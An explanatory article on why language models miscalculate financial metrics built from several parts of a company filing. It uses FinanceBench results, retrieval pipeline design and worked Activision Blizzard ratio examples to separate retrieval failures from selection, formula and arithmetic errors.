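# Why language models miscalculate figures drawn from several parts of a financial report, and how to tell this from failing to find them

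## What does a question about company accounts require?

Financial question answering means answering questions about a company from the reports it publishes. Analysts have long done this by hand, looking up figures such as revenue or debt, calculating a margin or a ratio, and basing a judgement on the result. Large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce text, now do part of that work. Some questions need only one number from a page, but others need several numbers from different pages and a formula to combine them. A model can get the second kind wrong because it never received one of the numbers, or because it received them all and combined them incorrectly. Telling these failures apart requires some knowledge of what the reports look like and what a calculated answer involves.

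### The filing and its three statements

The documents are filings, the reports that listed companies must publish. Most public companies in the United States file a Form 10-K every year with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and a shorter Form 10-Q after each of the first three quarters. A 10-K follows a set order of topics, which the SEC's *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q* explains item by item for investors. The early items describe the business and its risks. Item 7 is management's account of the year, and Item 8 contains the audited financial statements and the notes that explain them. A 10-K can run to 250 pages, but most of the numbers an analyst wants are on three or four of them.

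Three financial statements supply most of the figures needed to answer questions about company accounts. Activision Blizzard's *2019 Annual Report* (2020), which reprints them from the company's 10-K, is a convenient example. Activision Blizzard made video games such as *Call of Duty* and *World of Warcraft*.

The income statement covers a period, usually a year or a quarter, and runs from revenue down to profit. In 2019 the company had revenue of $6,489 million and costs of $4,882 million, and its net income after interest and tax was $1,503 million. The balance sheet lists what the company owned and owed on a single day. On December 31, 2019, the company had assets of $19,845 million and liabilities of $7,040 million, and the remaining $12,805 million belonged to shareholders. The cash flow statement covers the same period as the income statement and shows the cash that came in and went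 out. In 2019 operations brought in $1,831 million, while investing used $22 million and financing used $237 million.

Accountants call a figure that builds up over a period a flow, and a figure that holds on one date a stock. The difference matters when someone divides one by the other, because a year of revenue has two matching balance sheets, one from the start of the year and one from the end.

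### Why one quantity has so many figures

Finding the right revenue figure in a filing takes more than looking up the word "revenue", because many numbers appear under that word and most of them are correct answers to other questions.

The years a filing covers are the most obvious cause. Activision's income statement has three columns, with total net revenues of $6,489 million for 2019, $7,500 million for 2018 and $7,017 million for 2017, so the 2019 figure will appear again in the next two annual filings. Older filings also repeat the main figures in a five-year table of selected data, which the SEC required until February 2021. The 2019 balance sheet has only two columns, for the ends of 2019 and 2018, so an analyst who wants the average of a balance-sheet item over 2018 has to open another filing to get the figure for the end of 2017.

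Quarterly results add more figures to choose from. Activision Blizzard (2020) gave five figures on one line for net revenues when it announced its results in February 2020: $1,986 million for the fourth quarter of 2019, $1,812 million as the earlier forecast for that quarter, $2,381 million for the fourth quarter of 2018, and the two full-year totals. The letter to shareholders at the front of the annual report also gives net bookings of $6.4 billion, the company's own measure of what it sold in the period, which is close enough to revenue that a careless reader could confuse the two.

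Company accounts also report figures for parts of the company. Activision Blizzard had three reportable segments, one of which was called Activision, the name most people used for the whole firm. Even total revenue is split on the face of the income statement, into $1,975 million of product sales and $4,514 million of subscriptions, licensing and other revenue.

Companies also correct figures they have already reported. In early 2019 Activision found an error in its 2018 taxes and revised that year's accounts, cutting the tax expense by $35 million. Its net income for 2018 is therefore $1,813 million in the audited filing that first reported it and $1,848 million in the audited 2019 filing.

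Some figures differ slightly for reasons other than error or revision. Cash at the end of 2019 is $5,794 million on the balance sheet and $5,798 million on the cash flow statement, because the cash flow statement includes restricted cash. Units also vary between filings, sometimes within one company. Adobe printed its 2017 statements in thousands of dollars and its 2022 statements in millions.

### Reading one figure

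The simplest question about a company's accounts is an extraction question, which a single figure or statement in the filing answers. The examples here come from FinanceBench (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023), a set of questions about public companies built to test language models. One of its questions is how many millions of dollars the packaging company Amcor had in net accounts receivable, the money customers still owed it, at the end of fiscal year 2020.

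The recorded answer is $1,616 million. It comes from one line of the balance sheet, "Trade receivables, net", which lists 1,615.9 for June 30, 2020 and 1,864.3 for a year earlier.

Even this takes a little care. The question has "AR" where the filing has "trade receivables". Amcor's year ends in June, so "year end FY2020" does not mean December. The reader must choose between two columns, and the answer on record is rounded to the nearest million. Other fiscal years can be more awkward. Islam and colleagues label a year by the calendar year in which it ends, so the twelve months ending in January 2023 count as FY2023, though nearly all of them fell in 2022. But once the reader has found the right line and column, they have the answer.

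A base metric is a figure reported in a single financial statement, such as net receivables. FinanceBench's annotators collected 18 base metrics from the three main statements, and included one only if line items within a single statement clearly represented it. A derived metric, which the FinanceBench paper calls a "derivative metric", is calculated from two or more base metrics. For example, net income margin is net income divided by revenue, and both figures appear on the same page. A growth rate is also a derived metric, because it is calculated from a base metric's current value and its value a year earlier.

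### Calculating another

FinanceBench also has a question about Activision Blizzard's fixed asset turnover ratio for fiscal year 2019. The ratio is the revenue a company earns for each dollar of its property, plant and equipment (PP&E), such as buildings and computers. The question gives the formula as "FY2019 revenue / (average PP&E between FY2018 and FY2019)" and requires an answer with two decimal places.

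Three figures go into it.

| Needed | Line in the filing | Where it stands | $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, FY2019 | Total net revenues | Income statement, column for 2019 | 6,489 |
| PP&E, end of FY2018 | Property and equipment, net | Balance sheet, December 31, 2018 | 282 |
| PP&E, end of FY2019 | Property and equipment, net | Balance sheet, December 31, 2019 | 253 |

The average of the two year-end values is (282 + 253) / 2 = 267.5. Revenue divided by that average is 6,489 / 267.5 = 24.258, which rounds to the recorded answer of 24.26. The arithmetic is simple, but there are several more chances to make a mistake than in the Amcor question.

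The question first requires finding three figures, on two pages, under names that do not quite match its wording. It refers to a "statement of income", while Activision's heading is "statements of operations". "PP&E" appears on the balance sheet as "Property and equipment, net", which omits "plant". FinanceBench varies such wording by design, using two or three names for each financial statement.

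The figures must then match in period and units. Revenue must be for the whole of 2019, and the equipment values must be from the start and end of that year. Using revenue from the neighbouring column gives a ratio of 28.04, and using fourth-quarter revenue gives 7.42. Neither result looks absurd to someone who doesn't know the company. Both statements here are in millions, but a figure in thousands from another document would make the ratio wrong by a factor of a thousand, which is easy to notice.

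Matching gets harder with quarterly data. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026) includes a task on a Chinese company's net asset turnover for the first quarter of 2024. The calculation uses revenue from that quarter alone and the average of net assets at the end of 2023 and at the end of the quarter. Another formula in the same task converts a turnover ratio into days, using 90 days for a first quarter, 180 for a half year, 270 for three quarters and 360 for a year.

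Someone also has to choose the definition. The Activision question gives the formula, but an analyst in a hurry might well leave it out, and reasonable people would then get different answers. Dividing by equipment at the end of 2019 alone, a common shortcut, gives 25.65 instead of 24.26. FinanceBench uses both averages and year-end figures. For AES, an electricity company, its answer on return on assets uses the average of opening and closing assets, but its answer on inventory turnover, where the question gives no formula, divides cost of sales by year-end inventory. Day counts also differ. FinanceBench uses a 365-day year to calculate that Amazon took 93.86 days to pay its suppliers in 2017. With the 360-day year used in the Chinese example, the same figures would give about 92.6 days.

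The remaining steps are computing and rounding, and their order affects the answer. If a model rounds the average from 267.5 to 268 before dividing, it gets 24.21, which is wrong in the second of the two required decimal places.

Derived questions can require more figures than this. Another question about Activision concerns capital expenditure as a percentage of revenue, averaged over 2017 to 2019. It requires six figures, three from the cash flow statement and three from the income statement. The yearly percentages are 2.2%, 1.7% and 1.8%, which average 1.9%. The question could also mean total capital expenditure divided by total revenue for the three years, but by luck that also gives 1.9% to one decimal place, so the ambiguity doesn't affect the answer.

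### How the pages reach the model

All of this supposes that the reader has the filing open at the right pages. A language model often does not. Many systems keep a large collection of filings and give the model only a few passages from it, a passage being any stretch of a filing, such as a paragraph, a table or a page, that holds part of what an answer needs. Retrieval is the step that selects them. Kobeissi and Langlais (2026), in *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering*, describe a plain version of such a pipeline (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the usual name for the method). It works like this:

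1. Software extracts the text of every page and splits it into pieces of 1,024 tokens, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Neighbouring pieces overlap by 128 tokens, so that a sentence at the boundary does not get lost. Each piece keeps a label with its document and page number.
2. A second model, the embedding model, turns each piece into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a database called a vector store holds the lists. When a question arrives, the embedding model converts it in the same way, and the system ranks the pieces by how closely their numbers resemble those of the question.
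3. The five pieces at the top of the ranking go into the prompt, together with the question.
4. The language model writes an answer from that prompt.

Some systems rank pieces by shared keywords, some combine a keyword ranking with a ranking by meaning, and some fetch twenty pieces and use another model to reorder them before keeping five. A system can search a single filing or, as in one of Islam and colleagues' set-ups, all 360 documents behind their questions.

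In the plain version, the language model works from at most about 5,000 tokens, however large the collection is. That can be enough for the Amcor question, which needs only the piece with the receivables line. The Activision question needs at least two pieces in the top five, because the balance sheet and the income statement are on separate pages and the software splits each page separately. The question also shares few words with those pages, which makes them harder to rank. "Fixed asset turnover" appears on neither page, and "PP&E" does not appear on the balance sheet. Kobeissi and Langlais try to reduce this mismatch by adding "property plant equipment" to a question that contains "PPE" before the search. Filings also repeat the same templates every year, so last year's balance sheet, which has the 282 but not the 253, can rank almost as high as the right one.

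Suppose the top five search results include the income statement but no balance sheet. The prompt then contains 6,489 but not the equipment figure to divide it by. The model can decline to answer, or it can produce a ratio using an equipment figure that it recalls from training or makes up. Either way, this is a retrieval error, because the search did not return all the needed evidence. If both pages are in the prompt and the model answers 25.65, it has made a reasoning error, and a better search would not have helped. Someone who sees only a wrong ratio can't easily tell which error produced it.

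## Are calculated metrics harder for models than figures read off the page?

The claim that language models do worse on calculated figures than on figures read off a page goes back to FinanceBench, the benchmark that supplied the Amcor and Activision questions. When Islam and colleagues tested four models on it in November 2023, most of their set-ups did worst on the questions built from financial metrics. This is good evidence about how those systems performed but weaker evidence about why they did worse, because the metric questions differed from the others in more than their arithmetic.

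### How 18 metrics became 7,983 questions

Each of the 10,231 questions in FinanceBench has a recorded answer and the evidence for it. The questions cover 40 companies listed in the United States. Analysts wrote 25 questions that suit almost any company, such as whether it has paid a dividend in the past year, and applied them to 37 companies, giving 925 "domain-relevant" questions. Annotators wrote another 1,323 "novel-generated" questions, each about one company and one report, and were told to keep them realistic and avoid pure lookups. The remaining 7,983 (78%) are "metrics-generated" questions, which a program produced from templates.

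Two annotators went through the annual filings of 32 companies for 2015 to 2022 and recorded the 18 base metrics wherever a filing clearly had them. This came to about 14 metrics per filing and just over 2,300 per annotator. The program combined these into derived metrics and put both kinds into question templates, with 22 possible opening clauses and 14 possible endings to vary the wording. One question asks for PepsiCo's depreciation and amortization in 2021 (the yearly charge for its assets wearing out) as a percentage of revenue. The program also calculated the answers, so every metrics-generated question has a single number as its recorded answer.

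Islam and colleagues then labelled the 8,908 domain-relevant and metrics-generated questions by the reasoning they require. They counted 2,493 (28%) as information extraction, 5,897 (66%) as numerical reasoning, which means calculating or comparing numbers, and 518 (6%) as logical reasoning, which means making a judgement about what the filing contains. Of the numerical reasoning questions, 5,786 are metrics-generated. The other 2,197 metrics-generated questions, more than a quarter of that type, need no calculation. The Amcor question about receivables is one of them. "Metrics-generated" therefore doesn't mean "calculated", although people who cite the study easily confuse the two.

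### Sixteen configurations and 2,400 answers

For the test, Islam and colleagues drew 150 questions, 50 of each type. The domain-relevant questions consist of two examples of each of the 25 general questions, and they chose the other 100 at random from within the two remaining types.

The models were GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo from OpenAI, Claude2 from Anthropic and Llama2 from Meta. Some answered with no documents. Some received passages from one index of all the filings, or from a separate index of the right filing. Models that could fit the whole filing in their context received it. In the gold-evidence setting, models received the pages that annotators had marked as needed for the answer, so they didn't have to search. For metrics-generated questions, these pages were the complete financial statements involved. Not every model was tested in every set-up, but some were tested twice in the same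 one, with the question before the documents and then after them. This order mattered a great deal for long filings. In total there were 16 configurations and 2,400 answers.

Members of the team labelled each answer by hand as correct, incorrect or a failure to answer. They allowed tiny rounding errors and answers given in billions instead of millions. They marked an answer incorrect if its reasoning contradicted the evidence, even if the number was right.

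GPT-4-Turbo went through all five set-ups, with these results on the 150 questions:

| What GPT-4-Turbo received | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 14 (9%) | 5 | 131 |
| Passages from an index of all filings | 29 (19%) | 20 | 101 |
| Passages from an index of the right filing | 75 (50%) | 17 | 58 |
| The filing itself | 118 (79%) | 26 | 6 |
| Gold evidence | 128 (85%) | 22 | 0 |

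(The published table has 126 in the top right cell, but its totals only work with 131.)

These scores are out of date, since *DANA* (Luong, Dinh and colleagues, 2024) reported more than 90% on the same 150 questions within a year, but the pattern in the table is still informative. The study's best-known result, in the second row, is that GPT-4-Turbo with a retrieval system failed on 81% of questions. Of those 121 failures, 101 were refusals, mostly because the model lacked the page it needed. It refused no questions when given the gold evidence. The number of wrong answers, however, barely changed, from 20 in the second row to 22 in the last.

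Like GPT-4-Turbo, Llama2 got 29 questions right with the index of all filings, but it gave 104 wrong answers and declined only 17 times. Part of the difference in wrong answers is that Llama2 guessed when its evidence was missing, where GPT-4-Turbo refused, so counting wrong answers alone would exaggerate how much worse Llama2 is at reasoning.

### Which questions went worst

Islam and colleagues found that models typically did worst on the metrics-generated questions. They suggested that this was because many of these questions involve more complex numeric reasoning and need several passages from the documents. The other two types of question were also easier than planned. On review, many of the novel-generated questions needed only extraction, despite the instructions to the annotators, and a model could answer many of the domain-relevant ones from general knowledge. The public copy of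 the questions on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, includes one about what industry Amcor primarily operates in.

The exception was when the models had the whole filing in the prompt. GPT-4-Turbo then did better on metrics-generated questions than on either other type, and Claude2 did second best on them of the three types. Islam and colleagues inferred that these questions were difficult partly because the right information was hard to retrieve.

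The paper shows accuracy by question type only in a bar chart, though Islam and colleagues released the labelled answers along with the questions. Even the totals considerably limit the possible scores for each type. Given the whole filing, GPT-4-Turbo answered 118 of 150 questions correctly. If metrics-generated questions were its best type, it must have got at least 40 of those 50 right, because 39 in each of the three types would total only 117. With the index of all filings, it answered 29 questions correctly, so it got at most 9 right in its worst type. With the index of the right filing, it answered 75 correctly, so it got at most 25 right in its worst type.

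If the general finding holds for GPT-4-Turbo in those two set-ups, its score on the same 50 questions rose from at most 9 or 25, depending on the set-up, to at least 40 when the search step was removed. The model, formulas and arithmetic were the same, so calculation is unlikely to have been the main obstacle for this model.

In the long-filing test, Islam and colleagues cut any filing that was too long to its first 95,000 to 100,000 tokens. *AgenticRAG* (2026), a study of search systems for company documents that uses the same public questions, reports that the filings behind those questions average about 117,000 tokens, so some prompts must have lacked the end of the filing. Models still did best on the metric questions, so the cut can't have removed many of the statements needed to answer them.

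Metrics-generated questions were apparently the worst type again when the model was given just the right statements (the gold-evidence setting), since whole filings are the only stated exception. This ranking doesn't necessarily show that ratios are harder to calculate, because it also depends on how the model did on the other types. GPT-4-Turbo answered 128 questions correctly with gold evidence, so the worst of the three types had at most 42 correct. If it got 41 metric questions right in both settings, they could have been its best type with the whole filing and its worst with gold evidence, simply because the other two types improved.

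### Fifty questions is a small number

Sampling error is a further reason for caution about the ranking. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, a rough 95% interval for its accuracy on questions of that kind is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For the two sample sizes in the study it gives:

| Observed score | Interval with 50 questions | Interval with 150 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36% to 64% | 42% to 58% |
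| 80% | 69% to 91% | 74% to 86% |

The margin of error is larger when comparing two question types, because both scores are uncertain. With 50 questions of each type and scores near 50%, the margin on the difference is about 20 percentage points, or ten questions. With scores near 80%, it is about 16 points.

Every configuration used the same 50 metrics-generated questions, so the fact that they repeatedly came last is weaker evidence than it might seem. If the sample happened to include some unusually hard questions, they would have lowered every model's score. The jump from at most 25 correct answers to at least 40 is much more reliable evidence because it compares a model with itself on identical questions.

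Question type is also a poor guide to whether a question needs a calculation or a lookup. If the 50 metrics-generated questions follow the proportions of the full set, about 36 of them need a calculation and 14 don't. The first dozen of them in the public copy include four lookups, such as 3M's capital expenditure for 2018. The other two types also include calculations. One domain-relevant question is whether Amcor's quick ratio, a measure of its ability to pay its short-term debts, improved between 2022 and 2023. A novel-generated question about Adobe requires free cash flow as a share of net income for two years.

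This kind of mixing would tend to hide any real difference, but other features of the sample make metric questions look harder by comparison. Easy general-knowledge questions raise the scores of the types that contain them, and so does lenient grading. Islam and colleagues accepted valid answers that differed from the recorded one, mostly for qualitative assessments. Metrics-generated questions leave little room for this, because each has what *AgenticRAG* calls "a single unambiguous answer" (though some of the recorded answers are open to dispute). On the other hand, metric questions often include the formula, while a domain-relevant question about a quick ratio leaves the model to choose one. The published totals are not enough to work out the net effect.

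### Sorting the questions by what they need

A better approach is to sort the questions by the work they require instead of by the three types. *Enhancing Q&A with Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning and Iterative Reasoning* (Nguyen, Annunziata and colleagues, 2024) sorts 141 of the 150 public questions into seven levels of difficulty, leaving out nine whose source documents were missing or had broken links. Luong and colleagues, an overlapping team mostly from the company Aitomatic, later sorted all 150 and measured how several systems did at each level, with ten attempts per question.

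Two of those systems had the same filings and make a useful comparison. One is a plain pipeline that searches once and then answers. The other is an agent, a language model that works in steps and chooses its own searches, tools and calculations. This agent used a common design called ReAct.

| What the question requires | Questions, Nguyen and colleagues | Questions, Luong and colleagues | One search | Agent |
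|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve one data point | 53 | 56 | 71% | 85% |
| Compare a few data points | 18 | 23 | 83% | 90% |
| Calculate the change in one figure over time | 8 | 9 | 78% | 69% |
| Calculate a complex metric from several data points | 47 | 43 | 31% | 88% |
| Calculate such a metric and judge it | 9 | 10 | 14% | 60% |
| Explain what drove a change | 2 | 2 | 70% | 70% |
| Other advanced questions | 4 | 7 | 43% | 37% |

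Calculation is the main task in 64 of the 141 questions by the earlier count and in 62 of the 150 by the later one. The sorting clearly involved some judgement, since Luong and colleagues had nine more questions to place yet put four fewer in the level for complex metrics. By either count, the public sample has more calculated questions than metrics-generated ones, even when the metrics-generated ones include lookups. If about 36 of the metrics-generated questions need a calculation, then about 26 calculated questions were in the two types that Islam and colleagues compared them with.

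The single-search column is the best support for the original claim. The system scored 71% on single data points and 31% on complex metrics, a gap of 40 points with a margin of error of roughly 18. Neither easy general-knowledge items nor the mixing of types can account for much of that gap, so calculated metrics were harder for a system of that design.

The gap disappears for the agent, which scored 85% on single data points and 88% on complex metrics. Luong and colleagues' own system, an agent with a store of financial definitions and formulas written for it, scored 95% and 100%. Better searching may not explain all of this, because an agent of this kind also breaks a calculation into steps, which could prevent reasoning errors too. The agent did worse, at 60%, on questions that required it to judge the metric after calculating it, though there were only ten of these.

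The nine questions about a change over time need arithmetic, but usually on two neighbouring figures from the same line of one statement, as with Amazon's revenue growth in 2017. The single-search pipeline got 78% on them, slightly more than it got on plain lookups. This suggests that gathering figures from several places causes more of the trouble than calculating with them, but nine questions are too few to settle this (the margin of error is about 27 points).

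### Changing only the search

Nguyen and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to isolating retrieval. They started with a plain pipeline built on GPT-3.5-Turbo and changed one component at a time. In one version they trained the embedding model, which does the search, on 100 of the FinanceBench questions, and in another they trained the answering model on the same 100. They tested on the 41 held-out questions, grouped into easier ones (the first three levels) and harder ones (the other four, which are nearly all calculations).

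The plain pipeline answered 55% of the easier questions and 16% of the harder ones. Better search alone raised those scores to 73% and 35%. Training the answering model instead raised the easier score to 64% but left the harder score at 16%. The percentages imply only about 19 harder questions, so the gain from better search on that group amounts to three or four more correct answers.

They also kept both models as they were and added a loop in which the system searches, checks what is still missing and searches again. Over all 141 questions, this raised the easier group from 63% to 91% and the harder group from 18% to 69%, narrowing the gap from 45 points to 22. In one example, about Verizon's quick ratio, the pipeline without the loop replied that its passages did not include the current assets and current liabilities. Once the loop had found cash of $2,605 million, receivables of $24,506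 million and current liabilities of $50,171 million, the same model correctly calculated the ratio as 0.54.

Even so, half of the gap remained, and a result from a smaller model suggests that retrieval is sometimes the lesser problem. Kobeissi and Langlais tested the 50 metrics-generated questions on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model small enough to run on a single graphics card. When they restricted the search to the right filing, it found on average 68% of the pages needed for these questions, against 60% for all 150. Such an average can overstate how useful the search was, because a ratio can't be calculated if one of its two pages is missing. The model's answer matched, within a tolerance of about 3%, on 13 of the 50 questions (26%) when it had the right filing to search, and on 17 (34%) when the search covered only the gold pages, which are the ones needed for the answer. Qwen therefore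 failed on two thirds of the questions even when limited to the right pages, whereas GPT-4-Turbo had answered at least 40 of the 50 correctly from entire filings.

### What the study established

Islam and colleagues showed that the retrieval systems of late 2023 were unreliable on questions about company accounts, and that they usually did worst on questions built from metrics. Later work on the same questions supports a narrower claim, that calculated metrics were much harder than lookups for systems that searched once and then answered. The reason is less clear, because questions that need a calculation usually need more passages as well, and in this sample they also differed from lookups in wording, in how strictly people could grade them and in how much general knowledge would help.

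A cleaner test would keep the company, the statements and the style of question fixed, and vary only whether the model has to report a base metric or calculate something from it. The full FinanceBench set has nearly everything this requires, with 2,197 metrics-generated questions that need no calculation and 5,786 that do, all produced by the same program about the same 32 companies. The 5,786 are also labelled by whether the answer needs one financial statement or several, which would help separate the effect of calculating from the effect of collecting figures from different places. Islam and colleagues tested 50 metrics-generated questions and published no separate scores for these groups. Their open release covers only the 150 sampled questions, so anyone running the larger comparison has to license the rest from Patronus AI, which published the benchmark.

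## What goes wrong between the right pages and the right answer?

A model that has all the pages it needs must still pick out the right figures, combine them with the right formula and do the arithmetic. Small models such as Qwen-2.5-7B often fail at this stage.

Reasoning errors include selection, formula and calculation errors. A model makes a selection error when it takes the wrong figure from the right evidence, such as a figure for the wrong year or line, or one with the wrong unit or sign. It makes a formula error when it has the correct figures but combines them using the wrong definition or operation. It makes a calculation error when only the arithmetic is wrong.

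### Why three figures are riskier than one

Suppose a model reads any single figure correctly with probability 0.97, chooses the right formula with probability 0.95 and gets the arithmetic right with probability 0.99. (I.e. invented numbers, but plausible ones.) Activision's fixed asset turnover needs three figures, so the chance of a right answer is

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.86

The model correctly answers a question that needs one figure and no calculation 97% of the time. Its accuracy is 11 points lower on the ratio, even though it reads each figure just as accurately. With six figures, as in the question about Activision's capital expenditure over three years, the chance of a correct answer falls to 78%.

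Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the steps fail independently, and often they don't. A model that mistakes 2018 for the year in question will probably take every figure from 2018. When misreadings occur together like this, the same number of them affects fewer questions, so the model gets more answers right. If the three readings always succeed or fail together, the chance of a right answer is 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.99, or 91%. Some shared mistakes also cancel out. If a model takes both revenue and equipment to be in thousands of dollars instead of millions, the ratio is still 24.26. So 86% is probably too low for a model with these error rates, provided that it reads each figure as accurately when it needs three as when it needs one.

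Real reading rates can be well below 97%, though, and they can differ between the current-period and prior-period columns. Nandula (2026), in *Show Your Work*, tested ten small open models on 1,000 questions about 90 recent filings. Each question was about a single figure and came with three pages, including the right one except in 125 questions designed to have no answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b read 97% of the current-period figures in the main statements correctly, but only 83% of the prior-period ones. The Activision ratio needs two current figures and one prior figure. If errors are independent, a model with these rates would read all three correctly 78% of the time (0.97 × 0.97 × 0.83), and it could still choose the wrong formula or miscalculate. The true reading rates may be a little higher, since Nandula counted an answer as correct only if the model also quoted its source word for word.

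### One ratio and its wrong answers

The correct calculation for Activision is 6,489 / 267.5 = 24.26. The table shows what some single mistakes would do to it.

| Type of error | What the model does | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection (period) | Takes revenue for 2017 | 7,017 / 267.5 | 26.23 |
| Selection (line) | Takes net bookings for revenue | 6,390 / 267.5 | 23.89 |
| Selection (line) | Takes product sales for total revenue | 1,975 / 267.5 | 7.38 |
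| Selection (unit) | Takes revenue alone to be in thousands | 6.489 / 267.5 | 0.02 |
| Formula | Uses year-end equipment, not the average | 6,489 / 253 | 25.65 |
| Formula | Adds the two equipment values but forgets to halve them | 6,489 / 535 | 12.13 |
| Calculation | Drops the carried 1 in 282 + 253 and gets 435 | 6,489 / 217.5 | 29.83 |
| Calculation | Rounds the average to 268 before dividing | 6,489 / 268 | 24.21 |

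The 0.02 is obviously wrong, but 23.89 is within 2% of the right answer and 25.65 is within 6%.

None of the three figures is negative, so an example of a sign error requires a slightly different question, such as one about turnover based on net bookings. The results that Activision Blizzard announced in February 2020 list the effect of deferred revenue on 2019 as (101), where the parentheses mean the number is negative. Adding this to revenue gives net bookings of 6,388, which the company rounds to $6.39 billion. A model that ignored the parentheses would get 6,590 and calculate turnover as 24.64 instead of 23.88.

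### Wrong columns and wrong units

Nandula's test is useful for studying selection errors because none of its questions needs a formula. A program checked that each answer named one of the three pages, quoted it exactly and gave a value that appeared in the quote. In the basic set-up, the ten models together gave 944 wrong answers that passed these checks. Of these, 57% had the right digits but the wrong scale, 30% came from a different period or column of the right line, and 13% came from the wrong item. Nandula did not grade signs, because companies print negative values inconsistently, so the count excludes sign errors.

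One of the 944 concerned Bank of America's net change in derivatives over the first nine months of 2025. Qwen3.5-9B, the most accurate of the ten models, found the right line, which has four figures. The model answered −2,874, but the recorded answer was 3,145, in another column of that line.

These 944 answers make up only about a quarter of the failures on answerable questions. In the rest, the model missed the figure or its answer failed a check. The percentages therefore describe the mistakes that would get past a reader who checks the quotation but not the column heading. Unit errors probably matter less for ratios than they do here. If both figures come from statements in the same unit, a shared mistake cancels out, and if only one is wrong, the result is usually absurd, which makes the error easier to catch than a figure from the wrong column.

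Accuracy also depends heavily on where a figure appears in the filing. The ten models together were right on 79% of current-period figures in the main statements, but only 46% of figures for business segments and 41% of figures in running text. A model asked for the turnover of one division therefore has a harder reading task as well as a calculation to do.

Five of the models can be set to reason at length before answering. With this setting on, all five gave fewer wrong answers that passed the checks, and the drop was statistically significant for four of them. GLM-4.6V-Flash, for example, went from 110 such answers to 61. This suggests that many selection errors come from reading a table too quickly rather than from being unable to understand it.

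### Formulas that nearly fit

The year-end shortcut in the table is a typical formula error because analysts do use that formula, but the question asks for a different one. Profit causes similar errors because a company may report it in more than one way. Activision's operating margin for 2019 was 25% under standard accounting rules and 33% on the company's own adjusted basis, which leaves out costs such as restructuring. Earnings per share were $1.95 as reported and $2.31 as adjusted. Using the adjusted figure makes the price-to-earnings ratio about 16% lower, whatever the share price.

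The adjusted profit could also count as a selection error, because the model took one figure where the question needed another. But that figure is wrong only because the question calls for a different definition of profit. People who sort errors by hand don't all classify such cases the same way.

Other formula errors leave out a term. *FinanceReasoning* (Tang, E and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The model had to calculate a fund's return on soybean futures, which are contracts to buy soybeans later at a fixed price. It correctly added the gain in price (1.387%) and the interest on the collateral (0.15%), and answered 1.537%. But it left out the 0.684% loss from replacing the expiring contracts with more expensive ones, which reduces the return to 0.853%.

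A model can also correctly solve an equation that doesn't describe the problem. In one example from *FinChain* (2025), GPT-5-mini had to rebalance a portfolio. It wrote 47,408 + x = 0.8 × (60,427 + x) and correctly solved this as x = 4,668. But rebalancing moves money within a portfolio and leaves the total unchanged, so the x on the right-hand side should not be there. Without it, the answer is 933.60.

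Errors like these make up a larger share of mistakes as the subject gets harder. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025) tested models on questions from the three levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst exam. Missing or mistaken knowledge caused about 40% of the mistakes that OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini made at Level I, and more than 70% at Levels II and III. This category covers more than formulas, but a wrong formula is one of the main ways missing knowledge leads to a wrong number.

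### Rounding, slips and how models add

Many calculation errors are small. In another example from Tang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 had to price an option giving its owner the right to sell a share at a set price. It chose the right formula but took the natural logarithm of 150/140 to be 0.06908 instead of 0.06899, and rounded other steps too. It answered $5.44, when the right price was $5.46.

*XFinBench* (2025) reports the same pattern in a sample of 400 responses from o1 to financial calculation problems. The two main causes of error were rounding partway through a calculation and using wrong or incomplete formulas. Rounding errors often occurred in otherwise correct reasoning, while formula errors were more common where the reasoning had also failed.

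A language model without a calculator has to compute sums internally, and researchers don't yet have a single account of how it does so. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) presents evidence that models use separate circuits for separate digit positions, such as one for the units and another for the tens. It also describes two other accounts. Nikankin and colleagues argue that models rely on a "bag of heuristics", such as neurons that respond when a result is divisible by five. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that models represent numbers as points on a spiral and add them in a way that resembles turning the hands of a clock.

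*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of looking inside models, includes a test of whether a model keeps track of the carried 1 as children learn to do at school. The researchers took the model's internal state from one sum, put it into another, and checked whether the answer changed as a different carry would require. The method failed completely once they separated the carry from changes in the tens digit, though it had seemed to work on sums where the two always went together. If models handle digits more or less separately, an answer with one wrong digit, such as 435 for 282 + 253, is a natural mistake. This research gives no error rates for financial questions, so we can't tell from it how much such mistakes matter there.

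### Three counts of what goes wrong

One research group at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications published three benchmarks in 2025 and categorized a sample of model failures on each. *FinanceReasoning* gives the model text and tables that contain every fact it needs. *FinMMDocR* (Tang, E and colleagues, 2025) uses questions about research reports and filings that average 51 pages, which the model receives as page images. *FinMMR* (Tang, E and colleagues, 2025) uses images of individual tables and charts, about two for each question.

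| | FinanceReasoning | FinMMDocR | FinMMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini-high | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Failures in the sample | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Misread or missed information | 7 (9%) | 78 | 30 |
| Misunderstood the problem or scenario | 20 (25%) | 33 | no such category |
| Wrong formula or faulty financial reasoning | 21 (26%) | 44 | 38 |
| Calculation | 32 (40%) | 5 | 32 |

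The FinMMDocR column adds up to 160 because one failure could have several labels.

FinanceReasoning also breaks errors down by difficulty. Tang and colleagues calculated each problem's difficulty from the program that solves it, as ln(operators) + ln(lines of code + pairs of parentheses). The Activision ratio, written as a five-line program with three operators and one pair of parentheses, would score ln 3 + ln 6 = 2.89, close to the average of 3.00 for their medium problems.

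| DeepSeek-R1's failures | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the problem | 35% | 25% | 20% |
| Formula | 5% | 30% | 35% |
| Extraction | 15% | 5% | 7.5% |
| Calculation | 45% | 40% | 37.5% |
| Share of all problems answered wrongly | 10.8% | 10.2% | 14.7% |

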